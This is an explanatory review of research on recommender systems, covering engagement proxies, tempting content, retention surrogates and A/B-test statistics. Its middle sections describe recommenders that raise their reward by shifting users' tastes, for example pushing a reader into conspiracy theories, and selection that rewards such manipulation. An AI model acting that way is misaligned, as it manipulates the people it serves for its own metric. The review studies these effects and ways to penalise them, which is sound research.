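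### Clicks that do not record how much people like something

Behaviour can misstate interests without any lapse of self-control. This happens in a model by Omar Besbes, Yash Kanoria and Akshit Kumar, which Shirali (2025) cites in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* for its distinction between popular and niche items. In each round, the platform recommends two items, and the user picks one of them or does something else. Popular items have a known, moderate value for everyone. Niche items have a high value for a small share of users, and the platform does not initially know who they are.

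An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Popular items are worth 1 to everyone, while niche items are worth 5 to one user in ten and nothing to the rest. Users who see two popular items pick one 95% of the time. When users see one item of each kind, those who value niche items always pick the niche one, and the others pick the popular one 90% of the time. One policy always shows two popular items. The other shows one of each in the first round, then shows niche items to users who picked the niche item and two popular items to everyone else.

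| Over five rounds, per user | Picks | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always two popular items | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| One of each in the first round | 4.73 | 6.73 |

The policy with higher engagement delivers only 71% of the other policy's utility. Its engagement is higher because each pick counts once, whether the item is worth 1 or 5 to the person who picked it. Finding the niche fans therefore adds little to engagement but a great deal to their utility.

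Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar propose a policy of this second kind, which begins with a mix of popular and niche items. The popular item keeps most users engaged while the platform learns who would prefer something else. They find that the policy comes close to the best possible result on both measures as the platform looks further ahead. In the example, the mixed start produces slightly fewer picks than the popular-only policy over five rounds, but more when there are more than nine rounds.

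This remedy works because a niche fan's choices reveal their preference as soon as the platform offers a niche item. It would not help the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, whose choices remain misleading however many kinds of content the platform tries.

### Why recommending only worthwhile items also fails

Recommending only what a system estimates is good for impulsive users can fail because they may not choose to consume it. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) gives the example of a co-author who ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The co-author finally watched the film on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

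In their model, each item has an "enrichment", its real value to the person, and a "temptation", its immediate appeal. People choose the option with the highest weighted average of the two, and the options always include something off the platform. The table uses invented values and equal weights.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long classic film | 8 | 2 | 5 |
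| Documentary | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Quiz show | 2 | 11 | 6.5 |
| Scrolling on another app | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Studying for an exam | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |

If the alternative is scrolling, a platform that recommends the film loses the user to the other app, and the user's enrichment is 1. Recommending the documentary yields 6. Adding the quiz show alongside it lowers enrichment to 2, because the user picks the quiz show over the documentary. If the alternative is studying, all three recommendations draw the user away from something better, so the platform should recommend nothing.

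Anwar and colleagues prove that, with full information, the best policy is to recommend in each round the item with the highest expected enrichment, allowing for what the user will choose. They estimate enrichment and temptation by combining choices with ratings, assuming that people give enrichment more weight when they rate than when they choose. Their method beat rival methods in simulations and on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. It suits services like Netflix and YouTube better than feeds of short posts, where people consume almost everything the system shows them.

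### How long a user must resist to retrain the system

Users can also try to correct the system by ignoring content they do not want more of. Shirali calculates how patient users must be to do this. In Shirali's model, system 2 decides whether to engage with an item, and system 1 decides for how long. The platform maximises engagement and learns about the user's type from each decision.

One of the examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. The singer's songs keep everyone listening for longer, so the platform plays them by default. If the person refuses a song, they get nothing in that round, but the platform learns to play calm music from then on. Let r(b) be the reward from calm music and r(a) the smaller reward from the singer. Refusing pays only if

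horizon > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

where the horizon is roughly the number of future rounds that the person takes into account. The condition comes from comparing one round of nothing followed by r(b) in every later round with r(a) in every round from now on.

If r(b) is 10, the horizon must exceed 2 rounds when r(a) is 5, 5 rounds when r(a) is 8, and 10 rounds when r(a) is 9. The cases that require a longer horizon have less at stake per round, but even a small loss adds up over hundreds of rounds. A person whose horizon is too short gives in completely, and the platform then records them engaging with the singer every time.

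This threshold applies when too few people share an interest to change the platform's default behaviour. Ben, the invented reader who replies to posts that infuriate him, is in a similar position and has to do more than the majority to make his interests clear.

A button for showing disinterest makes the task easier, even if pressing it costs the user a little effort. The required horizon falls to

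(r(b) − (k × r(a) − c)) / (r(b) − r(a))

where c is the cost of the signal and k is the average time people spend on the preferred content divided by the time they spend on the tempting content. With rewards of 10 and 8, k = 0.5 and c = 1, the threshold drops from 5 rounds to 3.5. The saving arises because the person no longer has to refuse every tempting item to make the point. They can press the button and still enjoy some of the songs.

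Shirali's results probably understate the difficulty. The model assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the platform understands their strategies perfectly. It also leaves the decision to engage entirely to system 2, but people often open an app on impulse.

### Return visits as a signal

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) propose that platforms infer utility from whether people come back. They object that users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model either visit or quit, whereas real users visit more or less often depending on how satisfied they are. They also allow for impulsive returns, which they distinguish from reflective ones by timing.

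They use a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. Each visit adds two terms to the user's rate of return:

a₁b₁e^(−b₁t) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂t)

Here t is the time since the visit. The first term is the effect of system 1 and the second is the effect of system 2. Each a is the expected number of further visits that the effect directly triggers, and each b is how fast the effect fades. The central assumption is that the impulsive effect, from system 1, fades faster, so b₁ is larger than b₂.

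Suppose a visit triggers 0.4 further visits through impulse and 0.2 through satisfaction, and these effects decay at rates of 2 and 0.1 per day respectively. Impulse triggers visits at a higher rate than satisfaction for about two days, by which time it has triggered 98% of the visits it ever will. A week after the visit, the effect of impulse has practically vanished, while half the effect of satisfaction is still to come. The useful information is therefore in the late returns, and a platform that counted all returns equally would be misled, because impulse causes twice as many in total as satisfaction does.

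Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, enough data on visits and their content can separate the two effects. In their experiments, recommending by estimated utility gave users much more utility than recommending by engagement. However, the data were synthetic and generated to fit their model, so the results show that the method can recover the two effects where they exist in that form, but not that real satisfaction fades slowly and real impulse quickly.

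The assumption would fail for users with a lasting habit. Agarwal and colleagues say that they do not model long-term addiction, in which people may keep returning regardless of their experience on the platform. Their method would probably count such returns as evidence of utility. It could also underestimate the utility of a good video to someone who used it to fix a tap and had no reason to come back.

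### Whether the reflective self is the one that counts

All of these models except that of Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar separate what people choose from what is good for them, and most equate what is good for them with what system 2 prefers. Kleinberg and colleagues call these system 2 preferences the person's "actual" preferences. A critic could reply that enjoyment in the moment is also real. In their model, every item that leads system 1 to keep consuming has a positive value to system 1, but the utility formula omits this value.

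Putting it back shows how much depends on the omission. Let each item in the unwanted part of the session be worth x to the user, with the rest of the first example unchanged. Utility becomes

5 − (1 − x) × p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.75, this is 2 if x is 0, as in the original model, and 3.5 if x is 0.5. If x is 1, utility is 5 for any p, and if x is above 1, a stronger pull makes the user better off. The model's warning therefore applies only if the momentary pleasure is worth less than whatever else the user could have done with the time, though the pleasure need not be worthless. This condition is plausible for someone losing sleep, but less so for someone waiting for a bus.

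The critic can add that stated preferences are flawed too, since someone with an unwatched DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia* may have chosen it out of vanity. The best reply is that people act to restrain their impulses. They delete accounts, ask for break reminders and, in experiments on self-control, choose limits on their own use, whereas hardly anyone tries to make themselves less reflective. But this supports favouring reflective preferences only where people take such steps, and it does not justify overruling someone who is content to keep scrolling.

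Anwar and colleagues try to avoid the dispute by defining enrichment as whatever users really want to optimise, without reference to inner selves. This makes the model more general, but a company still has to choose how to measure enrichment, and the ratings the researchers chose again favour reflection.

Session length remains ambiguous whether impulsive or reflective preferences are treated as a person's true interests, because it combines time spent on items people wanted on reflection with time spent on items they consumed only on impulse. Audits that compare real feeds with people's stated preferences have to decide which set of preferences to treat as correct. Even one person's reflective preferences can change within a day. Shirali's listener wants calm music at work and the distracting singer in the evening, so a system that learned only one of these preferences would be wrong for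 part of the day.

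## Models and simulations of systems that change their users and suppliers

Shirali's listener changes tastes over the day regardless of what the platform does. But a platform can also change what its users like by what it shows them, and what its suppliers make by what it rewards. Most of the models so far treat tastes and posts as fixed, so they leave out both feedback loops. Researchers have studied these loops largely through theory and simulation, since nobody can observe a real user's preferences directly or rerun a platform's history under a different ranking.

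### Making users easier to predict or please

Suppose a feed shows a reader one article a day. The reader clicks on 40% of a varied mix and on 30% of football rumours, but ten days of nothing but rumours would turn them into a fan who clicks on 60%. A system trained to maximise only the next click shows the varied mix. Over 30 days, though, the mix gets 12 clicks and the rumours get 15, with 3 in the first ten days and 12 in the remaining twenty. A system trained to maximise clicks over the month can therefore get more clicks by changing the reader's tastes, even if nobody intended it to.

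This complicates the proposal to reward return visits instead of clicks. Measuring behaviour over a longer period can capture users' regret, but it also means that a change in the user can have time to increase the system's reward.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike point out that a recommender can raise its accuracy either by predicting its users better or by changing who uses it and what they like, for example by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict. They call an incentive "hidden" if the training method keeps the system from learning to act on it. Training on immediate reward tends to hide the incentive to change users, because doing so increases reward only later.

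Experiments by Krueger and colleagues show how selection can favour programs that give up immediate reward for later reward. In the simplest experiment, a program repeatedly chooses between "defect" and "cooperate". Defecting raises the current reward by half a point and lowers the next one by a full point, so a program that always defects averages −0.5 per round and one that always cooperates averages 0. Programs trained on immediate reward learned to defect, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier choices, so they scored well and were copied more often. Cooperation became common, especially in large populations with frequent selection, although each copy still learned only from immediate reward.

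Immediate reward is not a complete safeguard, even without selection. Q-learning, a standard learning method, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its previous action except when it occasionally chose at random, so it credited cooperation with rewards that its earlier cooperation had produced.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers used the service more when the top article interested them more. Selection among 20 recommenders produced higher accuracy sooner, but also faster changes in who used the service and larger changes in what they liked. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, apparently because weaker ones could not exploit the opportunity to change their users.

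A company that tests many versions of a feed and keeps whichever does best on a long-run launch metric is doing something analogous, though not identical. Suppose every version ranks by the next click, but a prediction error makes one of them show the reader football rumours. That version loses a ten-day test by 3 clicks to 4 but wins a 30-day test on the same readers by 15 to 12, so the company launches it.

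One remedy, called "context swapping", is to repeatedly move each system between groups of users so that it does not benefit from having changed them. This greatly reduced the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation. In an A/B test, moving readers between versions would also prevent a company from telling which version had made them leave.

### Simulated shifts in preference

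*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) measures how far a recommender shifts its users' tastes, then tries to limit the shift. Its model represents tastes as positions on a circle. Users start near 130° and choose items close to their own position, with some randomness. Their tastes change according to a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people drift towards preferences that are convenient to hold. For example, someone who expects a feed full of football finds it convenient to like football, but also gives weight to what they like now. Users near 80° and 270° choose less randomly than users with similar tastes, so a system can get more engagement by moving people to those positions.

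Carroll and colleagues judged a shift in tastes by scoring how much the items a user chose would have appealed to that user with their original tastes, and with the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. Random recommendations stood in for having no recommender. The penalised systems maximised the sum of actual engagement and these two scores, while the others maximised engagement alone.

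| Recommender | Engagement | Score by original tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Immediate, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-run system got 31% more engagement than the immediate one by moving users into one region of the circle. What they consumed there had no value by their original tastes. The immediate system, with its short horizon, still pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

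The penalty reduced the long-run system's engagement by 30%, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but that a company dependent on advertising might consider large. The penalised system's high sum is also weak evidence in its favour, because the system was trained to maximise that sum. A more useful comparison in the table is that long-run planning gave the worst sum without the penalty and the best sum with it, so the planning was harmful only because the objective ignored changes in taste.

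These results assume that the designers know exactly how users change. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories to stand in for the users. A penalised system trained on this substitute scored 15.52 with the original simulated users, against 3.36 for an unpenalised one. The network estimated the unpenalised system's score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, but still ranked the two systems correctly. A company could use such a model to compare feeds before launch, though it should not trust the absolute scores.

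Neither baseline defines which changes are good, because a system that kept everyone at their original tastes would prevent people from developing new ones, and a random feed also influences people. Carroll and colleagues treat the baselines as regions known to be fairly safe, and accept that the penalty will also discourage some harmless or welcome changes.

### Which preferences should count

If a system can change its users' preferences, its designers have to decide which preferences it should satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose feed can expose him to conspiracy theories. He would rate the first exposure at −100, but once he believes the theories, he rates each further exposure at +100. The sum of the ratings as he gives them is 0 after two exposures and +100 after three, so any system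 that maximises this sum and plans more than two steps ahead will convert him.

A shorter horizon protects Bob but encourages clickbait, which raises engagement at once and erodes trust later, so no single horizon removes both problems. A system with a longer horizon would avoid clickbait, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences count, and find a flaw in each.

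| Preferences that the system satisfies | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Converting Bob pays |
| Those the person has at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those the person has at the start | People cannot change their minds, and may be pushed into something they come to hate |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system cannot help people improve on that course, and some harmful influence still pays |
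| Those of each moment, with a ban on influence | The system often has to do nothing |
| Those of the present step only | Clickbait pays |
| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to know which set that is |
| All those the person could come to have | The system may act only if none of them is worse off than under inaction, which often rules out everything |

Training chat assistants on users' approval roughly fits the second row, since people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

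The approach in the third row can fail, even though a system that ignores new preferences seems to have no reason to create them. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

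Ratings alone cannot determine which influence is acceptable. If Bob's feed offered piano lessons that he hated at first and came to love, the ratings could be the same, and many people would want the system to keep offering them. Better measurement would not help, because the analysis already assumes full knowledge of every preference Bob could have. A system may also have shaped people's reflective judgement, which weakens the case for simply following that judgement over their impulses.

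### Creators who respond to the ranking

In the second loop, the objective changes what suppliers produce. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who compete for a recommendation by investing in quality, which readers like, and in gaming tricks such as sensational headlines, which readers dislike. In their simplest example,

engagement = quality + tricks

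reader's utility = quality − tricks/t + α

creator's cost = quality + γ × tricks

where t is the reader's tolerance for tricks, α is the value of a post made with no effort, and γ is below 1, so tricks are cheaper than quality. A creator whose post the platform shows to the reader earns 1. Readers leave if their utility would be below 0, so the platform recommends the most engaging post that they would accept.

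If tricks take no effort (γ = 0), every creator adds them until the reader is only just willing to stay. A creator can then outrank the others only by raising quality, which lets the reader put up with more tricks, so quality and tricks increase together. No fixed level of effort is stable, because a rival could always do slightly more or give up and save the effort. In equilibrium, creators therefore choose their effort at random from a range.

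The table works out the average result for two creators and identical readers with t = 1 and α = 1.

| Ranking | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Reader's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, tricks free | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| By engagement, γ = 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When tricks take creators no effort, engagement ranking gives readers better posts than random recommendation does, but leaves them no better off than if they had closed the app. Random recommendation gives creators no reason to make an effort, so readers receive plain posts worth 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when readers are alike and α is positive, engagement ranking always leaves them worse off than random recommendation. If α is zero or negative, readers gain nothing under either method.

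Utility cannot fall below zero in this model because readers can judge a post before they consume it. Real clickbait often works by preventing that judgement, so the model may overestimate the utility readers get from engagement ranking.

In the second row of the table, the average quality that readers see falls when tricks become harder, because creators must put more effort into them to compete and have less left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, as Twitter did, because this makes the tricks easier. In the example, however, easier tricks raise average quality from 0.14 to 0.67 but lower readers' utility from 0.08 to 0. The extra tricks cancel the whole gain, so average quality is also a misleading proxy for how much readers benefit.

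### When readers differ in their tolerance

The comparison with random recommendation can reverse when readers differ in their tolerance for tricks, t. A reader with t = 1 would only just accept a post with a quality of 0.5 and tricks of 1.5, while a reader with t = 2 gets a utility of 0.75 from it. Tolerant readers therefore gain whenever creators limit tricks to keep less tolerant readers.

For a version of the model based on watch time, Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with two types of reader in which engagement ranking leaves readers better off on average than random recommendation. These cases require the two types to have fairly similar tolerances. When the tolerances are far apart, creators tend to aim at one group or the other, and in some cases random recommendation is again better for readers. Immorlica and colleagues do not determine where the boundary lies in general.

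Wide differences between readers can also hurt the platform. When readers fall into many distinct groups, each creator can win only a small audience and so invests little in quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking by engagement can then produce less engagement than ranking by quality. A company interested only in advertising revenue might therefore benefit from measuring quality, even roughly, with occasional surveys.

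### Users who steer the system together

Users adapt to the system, as creators do. Some like or ignore posts to influence what the system shows to others. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata surveyed 100 people for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2026), and 32 said they had done this. Their paper models organised campaigns, such as those in which TikTok readers deliberately interact with books by marginalised authors.

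The model concerns collaborative filtering, in which a system predicts one person's tastes from other people's. To reduce computation, the system keeps only the strongest patterns in the ratings. Suppose 100 people rate a popular book 5, four people rate a niche book 5, and nobody likes both. The strength of each pattern is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings, which is 50 for the popular book and 10 for the niche one. If the system discards patterns weaker than 15, it recommends the popular book to everyone, including the four who have no interest in it.

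If 20 fans of the popular book pretend to like the niche book and rate it 4, the weaker pattern rises to 18.6, so the system keeps it and recommends the right book to all 104 people. The 20 campaigners still get the popular book because they rate it higher. If all 100 fans of the popular book join, however, the campaign fails because the two books seem to have almost the same audience. The weaker pattern drops to 7.8, and the four niche readers get the popular book again.

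Fedorova and colleagues derive conditions under which such a campaign helps some users and harms none. They also show that it benefits a platform that wants engagement, even when the campaigners mean it as a protest. In the example, the sum of the ratings rises from 520 to 600, while the value of the recommendations to the people who receive them rises from 500 to 520, so three-quarters of the apparent gain is pretence. Campaigners with worse motives could use the same mechanism, and Fedorova and colleagues suggest using their model to study bots and coordinated negative reviews.

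### Which assumptions the researchers have tested

Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that they built user drift into their simulated news recommender, so the simulation was bound to show drift. Their main finding does not depend on that alone, because they compared training with and without selection on the same simulated users. The pattern also held across other settings, as long as user types were about equally common at first and the audience changed faster than individual interests did. To support their assumption that exposure increases interest, they cite research in which people who had seen a fake news story judged it more accurate. That research measured belief, and readers may believe a story without wanting more like it.

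Carroll and colleagues ran their preference-shift simulations with designers who were wrong about how users choose from a list, and the predictions remained close to the best possible ones. They did not test whether real people's tastes change the way the simulations assume, and they deliberately chose a setting in which a system optimising for the long run would benefit from changing users' tastes.

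Immorlica and colleagues tested one prediction, that quality and tricks rise together, using a survey of 1,730 Twitter users who assessed posts from their own feeds. They measured tricks by the author's apparent anger and quality by the number of likes. The correlation was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Both figures are small, and likes are a doubtful measure of quality. If anger attracts likes directly, the same correlation would appear even if no creator invested in quality. Immorlica and colleagues did not test the claim about readers' welfare.

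Fedorova and colleagues came closest to a realistic system. They trained a language model to recommend young-adult books using real records from Goodreads, a site where readers log their books, and then added the interactions of an imaginary campaign. Recommendations improved considerably for the niche readers the campaign was meant to help, with little loss of overall accuracy. But the campaign included 80% of the users who mainly read popular books, which is far more than an organiser could expect.

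The most important unknown in the first loop is how quickly recommendations change people's tastes. Audits of YouTube's influence on viewing offer some evidence on this. In the football example, the rumours get more clicks than the varied mix because the reader becomes a fan in ten days. If it took twenty, the two would tie at 12 clicks each over the month, and if it took any longer, a system maximising monthly clicks would gain nothing by changing the reader's tastes.

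## Statistical tests of proxies on logs and past experiments

Companies can check a proxy against logs of what users did and archives of past A/B tests. Logs show which signals accompany an outcome. An archive can also show whether changes that raised a signal later raised the outcome, which a company needs to know before it makes the signal an objective.

### Inferring value from a signal of dislike

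Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it stands for. An intelligence test, for example, might instead measure practice at taking tests. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, applied the idea to Twitter's notifications about posts. They treated whether a recipient valued a notification as a hidden yes-or-no variable and estimated the probability of a yes from the recipient's behaviour.

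Logs don't record whether users value what they see, so "From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value" relies on one signal, called an anchor, whose meaning is assumed. Its anchor is Twitter's "See less often" button, which it assumes nobody presses on a notification they value. A like would be a weaker anchor because people also like posts to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

The anchor supplies a sample of notifications that people did not value. Suppose recipients reply to 2% of all notifications but to only 0.4% of those they mark "See less often". If half of all notifications have value, as Milli and colleagues assumed, then

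P(value | reply) = 1 − 0.5 × 0.4% / 2% = 0.9

The subtracted term is the share of replies that went to worthless notifications.

This simple version fails for clicks, because people often click on a notification before deciding that they dislike it. If they click on 20% of all notifications but on 50% of those they mark, the formula gives −0.25, which is impossible for a probability. On Twitter's data, a model of this kind gave negative results for eight of thirteen behaviours. Milli and colleagues therefore used a model in which people who click on or open a notification are more likely to press the button. The table shows some of their estimates from three days of data.

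| Behaviour | Probability of value, ignoring that people look before judging | Probability of value, allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watching a video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Reply | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Like | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweet | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Staying more than 20 seconds | 0.30 | 0.99 |

One assumption about how people use a button determined whether a click counted for a notification, raising the probability above its starting value of 0.5, or against it. The final model also accounts for combinations of signals, which a sum of ranking weights cannot do. A long stay in the app gives a probability of 0.91 if the person opened the notification from the phone's home screen, but only 0.64 if they clicked inside the app, where they already were.

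The model also requires the click rates for notifications that people value and for those they don't. Milli and colleagues estimated these by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random, which they assumed were all worthless, with notifications chosen by an algorithm, half of which they assumed had value. Under these assumptions, if people clicked on 7% of the random notifications and 10% of the chosen ones, a clicked notification would have a 0.65 probability of being valued. But an algorithm trained to increase clicks can raise the click rate without raising value, and the model would then count the extra clicks as evidence of value. Milli and colleagues warn of this and describe the step as a rough heuristic.

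There is also some reason to doubt the figure of 0.99 for a long stay. Someone who keeps watching on impulse and regrets it the next day may never press "See less often", so this anchor misses the behaviour that Kleinberg and colleagues modelled. The figure for replies is an average, and it would not fit Ben, the invented reader who replies to what infuriates him. Milli and colleagues checked that the ordering of the signals was plausible, but not whether the inferred value predicts survey answers or whether fewer people leave when Twitter optimises for it. They list both as evidence that a full validation would need.

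### The surrogate paradox

Most companies care less about the value of one notification than about outcomes such as retention, the share of users who remain months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Typical experiments last three days to three months, while the outcomes that platforms prioritise emerge over quarters or years. Experimenters therefore look for a surrogate, an early measurement from which they can predict a change's effect on the later outcome.

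Surrogates are vulnerable to causal Goodhart, in which a change raises the surrogate but not the outcome it stands for. For example, if half of a news app's users are satisfied, a change to the app could raise the surrogate while the share of satisfied users stays at half.

| | Clicks per week | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 14 | 90% |
| Dissatisfied users | 6 | 70% |
| All users | 10 | 80% |
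| All users, with a new headline style | 12 | 78% |

In the old data, 8 extra clicks are associated with 20 extra percentage points of retention, or 2.5 points per click. An analyst who sees the new headlines raise clicks from 10 to 12 would predict that retention will rise from 80% to 85%. Instead, it falls to 78%, because the headlines attract clicks to articles that disappoint readers. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which the surrogate (here, clicks) predicts the wrong direction for the long-run effect.

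The usual condition for avoiding it is that the change affects the outcome only through the surrogate. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) expresses this as independence, meaning that once you know a person's surrogate, knowing whether they got the change doesn't help predict the outcome. The new headlines break this condition, since a user who clicks 12 times a week is less likely to stay if the clicks were on misleading headlines. A second condition, comparability, is that the surrogate and the outcome have the same relationship in the new experiment as in the data the analyst learned it from.

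If the analyst learns the relationship from observational data, the proxy and the outcome must also have no hidden common cause. Satisfaction is such a cause in the example, because it produces both clicks and loyalty. The rate of 2.5 points per click would therefore be wrong even if the headlines affected retention only through clicks.

Participants in the workshop thought that reversals of sign were rare overall but more common when a change affects content quality, pricing or aggressive charging in games. In an experiment similar to the headline example, Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. The terms against clickbait and advertising farms mattered most. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active. The participants also suspected that published work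 overstates how often reversals happen, because reversals make interesting papers. There may also be an opposite bias, because a company that stops its tests after two weeks will miss a reversal that takes two years.

### The surrogate index

One remedy is to combine many early signals. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed this approach in *The Surrogate Index*, which circulated for years before its publication in 2026. The analyst uses past users whose outcome is known to fit a model that predicts the outcome from early signals. The model is then applied to every user in a new experiment, and the analyst compares the average prediction in the treatment and control groups.

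Suppose the news app also records how often people abandon an article within seconds. If the model adds 2.5 points of retention per click and subtracts 3.5 per abandoned article, and the new headlines cause 2 more of each, the index changes by 5 − 7 = −2 points. This is correct only because the count of abandoned articles happens to capture all of the disappointment. It would miss a disappointed reader who finishes the article and never comes back.

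In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at Netflix tested a simple surrogate index on 200 A/B tests of personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 test groups. The index used 14 days of an outcome to predict its daily average over 63 days. It led to the same statistical conclusion as the direct 63-day measurement in about 95% of cases. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% would also have passed at 63 days, and none turned out to be significantly harmful. The index identified 65% of all the changes that passed at 63 days. Zhang and colleagues estimate that running about 53% more short tests would make up for the missed improvements, which is worthwhile if extra tests take few resources.

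The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks, because about 79% of the two-month results were not statistically significant and a rule that always answered "no detectable effect" would have agreed with all of those. The paper also reports that 86.5% of the index's results were non-significant. Two methods whose shares differ by 7.5 points can agree in at most 92.5% of cases, which is below the reported 95%. The first 14 days also make up 22% of the 63-day average that they are used to predict. The test shows that two weeks of a metric predict two months of the same metric reasonably well, but not that clicks predict satisfaction.

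Sigerson and colleagues describe a 21-month experiment at Pandora, a music service, that varied how many advertisements listeners heard. Researchers compared the true long-run effects with estimates from observational data on users. The observational estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even with extensive statistical controls. Workshop participants still found biased indices useful when they led to the same launch decisions as the real outcome, but most validations include too few long experiments to show when an index fails.

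### Learning from past experiments, and the trap of shared noise

A company with an archive of experiments can avoid the hidden common cause. Each past test gives estimates of its effects on clicks and retention. If the tests that raised clicks also tended to raise retention, clicks look like a good proxy for changes of that kind. The usual measure is the covariance of the two effects across experiments, which is positive when they tend to move together.

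This comparison has a trap of its own, because both estimates come from the same people. If chance puts more enthusiastic users in the treatment group, clicks and retention will both seem to rise even when the change does nothing. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) sets out the resulting sum, in which the noise term shrinks as each experiment gets more users:

observed covariance = covariance of true effects + covariance of sampling noise

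Suppose the changes that raise clicks are mostly misleading headlines, so the true effects on clicks and retention have a covariance of −1, and noise adds +4. The naive estimate is then +3, and the company concludes that clicks are a good proxy even though raising them tends to lower retention. Running more experiments of the same size would only make the company more certain of +3. Experiments with eight times as many users would reduce the noise term to 0.5 and give an estimate of −0.5, which has the right sign but is half the true size.

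The correction is to estimate the noise covariance and subtract it, which here gives 3 − 4 = −1. This is feasible because the noise covariance depends on how the two metrics vary together among individual users, and a large company has millions of them. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, developed this method at Netflix, which uses it to build proxies. They took 96 comparisons between a treatment and a control group and shrank each experiment to a random subset of its users. With one million users per experiment, the slope relating long-term to short-term effects was about 50% steeper than with 15 million, purely because of noise. The correction cut the median error in the covariance by about 63%. But they measured error against the corrected estimate from the full experiments, so the result is better evidence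 that the method gives consistent estimates on smaller samples than that those estimates are correct.

An analyst can avoid the subtraction by randomly splitting each experiment's users in half, then measuring the effect on clicks in one half and the effect on retention in the other. The two errors then come from different people, so the noise covariance is zero and the estimate averages −1 in the example. However, the estimate is less precise because each effect is measured on half as many people.

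None of these corrections removes effects that bypass the proxy. Bibaut and colleagues show that if a change's direct effect on retention is unrelated to its effect on the proxy, their method recovers the part of the retention effect that passes through the proxy, but not the rest. If the direct effect is related to the effect on the proxy, as when the same feature of a headline attracts readers and then disappoints them, the method cannot recover even that part.

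### Choosing among proxies

A proxy that tracks the outcome closely may be too noisy to use. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine the two considerations in a measure they call proxy quality, the correlation between a change's estimated effect on the proxy and its true effect on the long-term outcome:

proxy quality = correlation of true effects / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true proxy effects)

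The table applies the formula to two invented proxies. The noise ratio, which is the fraction under the root, is inversely proportional to the number of users.

| Proxy | Correlation of true effects | Noise ratio | Quality | Quality with eight times the users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return visits | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Clicks | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The company should use clicks in the small experiment and return visits in the large one. Tripuraneni and colleagues automate this choice at Google by weighting several metrics according to the size of each experiment. They first use a statistical model to separate true effects from noise, because the noise in many of their metrics correlated at about 0.6 with the noise in the outcome.

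The method was fitted on part of an archive of 307 A/B tests from an industrial recommender and evaluated on the rest. Sensitivity is the share of tests in which a metric showed a significant effect. The proxy score rises when a metric's significant results match those of the long-term outcome and falls when they contradict them.

| Metric | Sensitivity | Proxy score | Proxy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
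| New combined proxy | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Earlier combined proxy | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| First single metric | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Second single metric | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
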